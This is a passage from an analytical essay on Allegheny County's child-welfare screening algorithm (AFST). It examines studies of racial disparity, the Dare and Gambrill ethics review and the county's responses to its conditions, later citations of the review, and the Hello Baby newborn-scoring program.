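| Screened in, scores of 18 to 20 | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Child removed within three months | 3.7 | 1.9 |

These results are compatible with the ACLU's. Before the launch, screeners were more likely to screen in Black families than white families with the same score. The label led them to investigate more high-scoring families, and the increase seems to have been concentrated among high-risk white families. The gap in investigations could therefore shrink even though Black families kept getting higher scores and did not necessarily face less intrusion.

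Two of the study's authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, have a stake in the result because they built the AFST under contract, still work with the county and disclose interests in a data analytics company. The paper still reports some findings unfavorable to the tool. The overall gap in screening fell sharply when the county introduced the tool but later rebounded, and the reduction lasted only among the highest-risk referrals. Among those referrals, the share that staff investigated with no removal within six months increased for both races. The result for removals is also less certain than the screening result. When the researchers used referrals that the law requires the county to investigate as a control group, the reduction was similar, at 1.7 points, but significant only at the 10 percent level.

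In an earlier version of the paper, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023) focused on removals among investigated families and offered two explanations for the smaller racial gap in that group. The tool might have led staff to find problems earlier, so that help at home replaced some removals of Black children. Or it might have flagged Black families with a low risk of removal in the near future, whom screeners would otherwise have left alone. In that case, the removal rate among investigated Black families would fall only because staff were investigating more of them needlessly. Counting removals among all discretionary referrals, including those that staff screened out, avoids part of this problem. They reported this calculation as a supplement in 2023, when it showed a smaller reduction in the gap, and made it their main analysis of removals in 2026.

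Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that fewer children entered foster care within six months of being screened out. The rate fell from 1.50 to 1.17 percent for referrals involving white children and from 3.02 to 2.70 percent for those involving Black children. They treat these placements as serious maltreatment that screeners missed, so by their measure children of both races benefited, and white children benefited more.

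*Better Together?*, a randomized trial of a similar tool in Colorado, also found that giving staff the score reduced racial disparities in contact with child protection. But only 4 percent of the children involved with the agency there were Black, and the trial is part of a research program led by Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein.

The Allegheny study has a further weakness that more data from the same records would not fix. To separate justified from unjustified disparity, Rittenhouse and colleagues compared Black and white children with the same potential for future maltreatment, which they measured by foster care placement. By this measure, the unjustified gap in screening fell from roughly 9 or 10 points to 6 or 7. But if caseworkers and judges remove Black children too readily, the measure counts some of that bias as real danger. The researchers acknowledge that removal decisions can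 be biased and argue that the tool probably did not change how often such errors occur. This would support their estimate of the change, but the remaining disparity could still be larger than they report.

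## The reviewers' conditions, the county's response and later citations

Dare and Gambrill called the AFST ethically appropriate "subject to the recommendations in this report". Their replies on error, stigma and racial disparity depend on those recommendations, which they never collected in one list. Some are firm. They called monitoring "essential" and said the county must not use the tool as an opportunity to cut child protection resources. Others, such as keeping intervention as unintrusive as possible, are ways to make errors less serious. The table lists the main conditions with the county's April 2017 response and later events.

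| What the reviewers asked for | What DHS answered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols for data on relatives and others who are not the main concern of a call | Privacy was not an area of concern; it described no protocol | Screeners add relevant household members before they run the score |
| Room for experienced staff to judge how to respond to a high score | The score should never override clinical judgment | The highest scores carried a mandatory label, but staff investigated only 61% of those referrals under the first version |
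| Scores only for trained staff who need them | Agreed | Only screeners and supervisors saw scores; in 2019 DHS planned to explore wider use |
| Training against confirmation bias | Three hours of training on the score's meaning and limits | Screeners felt prepared, but most rarely or never searched further when a score was high |
| Supportive intervention, as unintrusive as possible | Agreed that intervention should protect, not punish | Version 2 added a default against investigating some low-scoring referrals |
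| Effective services | Shared the concern, but called the investigation the immediate intervention | Under the first version, 45% of investigated "mandatory" referrals led to services |
| Continuing monitoring | Two outside evaluations, weekly reports and a review of the model within a year | Evaluations continued, but early checks missed serious problems |
| Adequate resources | No answer | A staff shortage in late 2017 disrupted use of the score |

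### What DHS accepted and what it left out

DHS began its response by setting aside consent and privacy, including the use of relatives' records, because screeners could already see the data. Dare and Gambrill had made the same point but still wanted protocols. According to DHS's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), screeners check the caller's account against official records and add other relevant people in the household before they generate a score. Each person they add can bring more records into the calculation, so a protocol with rules on whom to add could have been useful.

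DHS did more about training. Before the launch, screeners spent three hours learning what the score meant, discussing realistic referrals and considering how much each score should influence the decision. Hornby Zeller Associates, which evaluated the county's rollout of the tool, surveyed screeners in September 2016 and February 2017. By the second survey, every respondent felt adequately prepared, and 94 percent said they understood what the score predicted and how to use it, according to DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions*. The published percentages suggest that only 16 people answered the first survey and 18 the second.

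Feeling prepared also doesn't show that screeners resisted confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that fits what one already believes. Only half were confident that the tool could assess risk, so blind trust was probably uncommon. But more than 60 percent rarely or never searched the records further when a score was high. Some had already searched. Others reasoned that the score used the same data. That is a weaker excuse, because screeners also complained that the tool could not recognize information that needed updating.

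DHS restricted access to the score as the reviewers had asked. By 2019, however, it was considering showing the score to managers and supervisors of investigations, or even using it in place of the state-required risk assessment. Investigators who know a family's score may look for problems that confirm it, and their findings are a better check on the score if they have not seen it. The county's current page mentions only screeners and supervisors as users.

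The county arranged more outside evaluation than it had promised. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023), Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince returned to study Version 2, including its effect on later referrals and removals. DHS had planned to revisit the model within a year, however, and the new version took more than two. Meanwhile, agencies changed how they classified behavioral health diagnoses, which altered some of the model's variables, and the software could not detect this automatically. DHS later admitted that its first quality checks had been insufficient.

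DHS never answered the condition on resources. In late 2017, turnover, medical leave and a rise in calls left the hotline short of staff. Screeners began sorting referrals into three piles by how serious they seemed before running the score. Some referrals in the least serious pile were later found to have high scores, sometimes after a week or two. Frontline managers did not report the problem, and DHS wrote that it was "lucky to catch the issue at all". It then gave the hotline extra support and began tracking how long referrals waited. DHS did not blame the shortage on the AFST, so this was not the kind of cut the reviewers had warned against.

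### The screening principle

The requirement that services be effective comes from the World Health Organization principle that a screening program needs a treatment for the condition it screens for. Dare had discussed this principle in his New Zealand report. Screening causes false alarms and worry, and people suffer these harms for no benefit if a correct diagnosis doesn't lead to treatment.

The AFST marks families as high risk and leads to investigations of some homes where no child is in danger. On Dare's broader reading of the principle, the county can justify this only if what follows helps children enough to outweigh the harm. Better prediction doesn't meet that requirement by itself. Dare and Gambrill ask what good it does to diagnose more asthma if nobody treats it effectively. They also ask how well the county trains its staff to assess families, show empathy and warmth, and measure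 results.

Dare and Gambrill are not quite consistent about interventions. They first cite Dare's 2013 conclusion that enough evidence supports interventions prompted by predictive models, but then treat the quality of the services on offer as an unsolved ethical problem. The second position is safer, because evidence about interventions elsewhere cannot establish that families in Pittsburgh will get good ones.

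DHS said that it shared the concern but that its immediate task was to find the right children to investigate. It described the investigation as the intervention that results from the prediction. In medicine, this would be like counting a follow-up test as the treatment. Some evidence supports the view that investigation itself helps, since children just above the threshold for a default investigation had fewer injuries in the next two months. But DHS's response does not answer the question about services.

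By the county's figures, about 27 in every 100 labeled referrals under the first version led to an investigation and then to services. Across all investigated referrals, the share accepted for services rose from 34 percent in a comparison year before the launch to 39 percent afterward. These figures don't measure whether the services worked. In 2019 DHS wrote that "far too many high-risk cases" still got no services or were poorly prioritized once staff had accepted them.

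### Clinical judgment and the mandatory label

DHS promised that the score "should never override the workers' clinical judgment" about whether to investigate, but a supervisor who wanted to close a referral labeled "mandatory screen-in" had to justify the decision in writing. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe the county's guidelines as strongly encouraging an investigation in these cases, which is more accurate than calling it "mandatory".

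Supervisors often declined to investigate labeled referrals. Under the first version, staff investigated 61 percent of them, compared with 47 percent of other high-scoring referrals, 42 percent of medium-scoring referrals and 31 percent of low-scoring referrals. Labeled referrals also had higher placement scores, so the label does not explain the whole difference between 47 and 61 percent. DHS concluded that its defaults had led to "only minimal additional concurrence with the model".

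The change from earlier practice is hard to measure using the county's summary figures. Hawn Nelson, Collins and Steif reported in a 2019 presentation, *Ethical Considerations in Predictive Analytics*, that staff had screened out 27 percent of the highest-risk cases before the tool existed. That figure seems to come from research data on individual children, while the later one counts whole referrals. If the two were comparable, they would imply that staff became less willing to investigate high-risk families after the launch. The before-and-after study of racial disparities, which compared referrals with similar scores, suggests the opposite.

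The mandatory label probably did not break the reviewers' condition. Dare and Gambrill suggested mandated home visits as one way to let experienced staff use their judgment, because staff could find during the visit that the score was wrong. DHS set itself a stricter standard by applying the promise to the decision to investigate. It formally kept that promise, since supervisors could refuse, but in 2019 it treated their refusals as a problem and considered a "stronger approach" to get more agreement with very high and very low scores.

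The screeners disagreed because many of the labeled children were older and the allegations did not seem to them like abuse or neglect. DHS replied that hospital data confirmed a higher risk of serious injury, including self-inflicted injury, and suggested that some of these young people needed help from outside the child protection system. If so, the score could accurately reflect the danger even if an investigation was a poor response, as the screeners thought.

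Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher who reviewed a later county model, viewed the overrides more favorably. In his *Draft Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling* (2019), he called them "a strong sign of critical independence", but warned that they might become less common as the county hired screeners who had never worked without the tool.

Version 2 also added a default for closing low-scoring referrals. If the highest score in a referral is below 11 and every child is at least 12 years old, staff close it unless someone overrides the default. This may spare some families an unnecessary investigation, as the reviewers wanted, but it gives the score more influence over the decision.

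### The change to field screens

Dare and Gambrill had pointed to required field screens as a correction for racial disparity, but when DHS launched the AFST, it lowered the general age limit for requiring them from seven to four. In its response, DHS presented this as a change made with ethics in mind. It said it was expanding discretionary field screens at any age, and noted the finding that field screens might reduce disparities. But that finding concerned required visits. A discretionary visit happens only if someone thinks it necessary, so any bias in that judgment can affect who gets one. The finding is also uncertain, because children under seven differ from older children in other ways.

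After this change, new reports about screened-out children aged four to six showed a slight but statistically significant rise. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* attributes such results to the AFST "and associated policies". The tool and the new rule were introduced at the same time, so the comparison can't separate their effects. But no other age group showed this increase, which makes the loss of required visits the most likely explanation. The county's summary does not break down the result by race, so it does not show whether the change also weakened the protection against disparity that the reviewers had valued.

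### How others cited the verdict

DHS addressed several of the conditions in its response and in its *Frequently-Asked Questions*, where it repeated the commitments on access and training. It left the conditions out of its shorter accounts. On its current page, the county reports that the analysis found the tool ethically appropriate, "particularly because it improved accuracy compared to prior approaches". Dare and Gambrill wrote before the launch, so they could not have found that the tool had improved accuracy. They had argued that predictive models in general are more accurate than the alternatives. In another version of the page, the county repeats their claim that not using the most accurate measure raises ethical issues, again without the conditions.

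Press coverage made that claim stronger. As quoted by NCCPR, Hurley's (2018) *New York Times Magazine* article, *Can an Algorithm Tell When Kids Are in Danger?*, and the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* opinion piece turned "significant ethical issues" into the view that not using the tool might be, or would be, unethical. A county could recognize such issues and still decide that other considerations outweighed them. The most accurate measure also might not be the AFST.

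Researchers have cited the review mainly as evidence of good process. In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) argue that agencies need a rigorous approach informed by ethics, and give Allegheny County's ethical analysis and impact evaluation as examples. Of the two, they call only the evaluation "independent", and they do not mention the reviewers' verdict or conditions.

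Critics have left out the conditions too. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) quote the two strongest sentences on accuracy from the review and conclude that the review "operates entirely within a framework of predictive accuracy". This overstates the case, since Dare and Gambrill also made their approval depend on services, training and resources. But Pandey and Saxena are right that Dare and Gambrill never ask whether signs of poverty should count as signs of danger to a child.

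They also identify a gap in Dare and Gambrill's conditions, which did not require the county to consult affected families or to let them see and challenge a score. In the county documents they studied, families whose data the tool uses never appear as participants in its design. The outside stakeholders Hornby Zeller interviewed came from service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and the family court. DHS says it invited more than 30 groups to open community meetings and that their feedback influenced the project.

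By June 2019, ethical review had become a routine part of how DHS planned predictive models. Katy Collins, who presented the county's part of the slides by Hawn Nelson and colleagues, listed it among the "process non-negotiables" and said that the most challenging uses needed an independent review. The first item on the list was a commitment to implement. That may be a sensible precaution against paying for research that nobody uses, but an agency already committed to a model may find it harder to treat a reviewer's conditions as reasons to stop.

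### Hello Baby

In the same presentation, Collins explained why DHS wanted to reach families before anyone called the hotline. In more than half of the cases where a child died or nearly died from abuse or neglect, nobody had made an earlier referral, so a tool used only after a call could not have helped those children.

By September 2020, the county was using Hello Baby, which scores newborns to decide which families to offer its more intensive support. The developers' *Implementing the Hello Baby Prevention Program in Allegheny County* (2020) describes the first version as preliminary and says an outside evaluation would inform later changes. Families can opt out before the county calculates a score, and those who are scored can refuse the services. Parents learn about the choice from a hospital handout and a notice sent to their home.

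NCCPR's *Cutting through the spin about predictive analytics in child welfare* (2022) argues that the AFST review had implied such a program would be unethical. It also quotes California's Department of Social Services as saying that scoring a whole population this way is unethical and violates families' privacy. Dare and Gambrill made a more limited claim, that at birth there is no independent reason to override the usual assumptions about consent. The county therefore needed either meaningful consent or a different justification, and it tried to meet this requirement by making the program voluntary.

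DHS commissioned new reviews from Veale and Deborah Daro, a researcher at the University of Chicago's policy research center, Chapin Hall. DHS planned to hire Chapin Hall as one of the program's evaluators, so this arrangement also linked a reviewer's institution to later work on the project. DHS answered the reviewers point by point, which it had not done in 2017.

Veale was most concerned about "function creep", in which an agency builds a system for one purpose and later uses it for another. He pointed out that deleting the scores would offer little protection, because anyone with the model and the family's records could recalculate them. He asked the county to pledge that it would use the model only to offer voluntary help, and to look for a way to make the limits on its use public and binding. DHS promised never to use the information in decisions about hotline calls or investigations.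 It said only that a local task force on public algorithms would examine issues such as making the limits binding. NCCPR doubts that even a public pledge would survive the political pressure after a child's death.

Veale also raised a concern similar to the earlier reviewers' condition on resources. He warned the county not to neglect other sources of information or give staff less time for each task because a score was available. This time DHS replied, but it gave only a general assurance that models would support clinical judgment and made no commitment on staffing or time.

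Daro mainly challenged the approach to consent. She wrote that an opt-out system is appropriate only if the risk to families is minimal and written permission is impractical. DHS answered that the opt-out covered only the running of the model, which "commits clients to nothing". This reply partly addresses the first requirement, though the county would keep the scores permanently for research and validation. The reply does not explain why hospital staff who were already handing parents a leaflet could not ask for a signature. Daro had also asked whether the county's institutional review board, a committee that protects people who take part in research, had approved the approach. DHS replied that the county had no such board.
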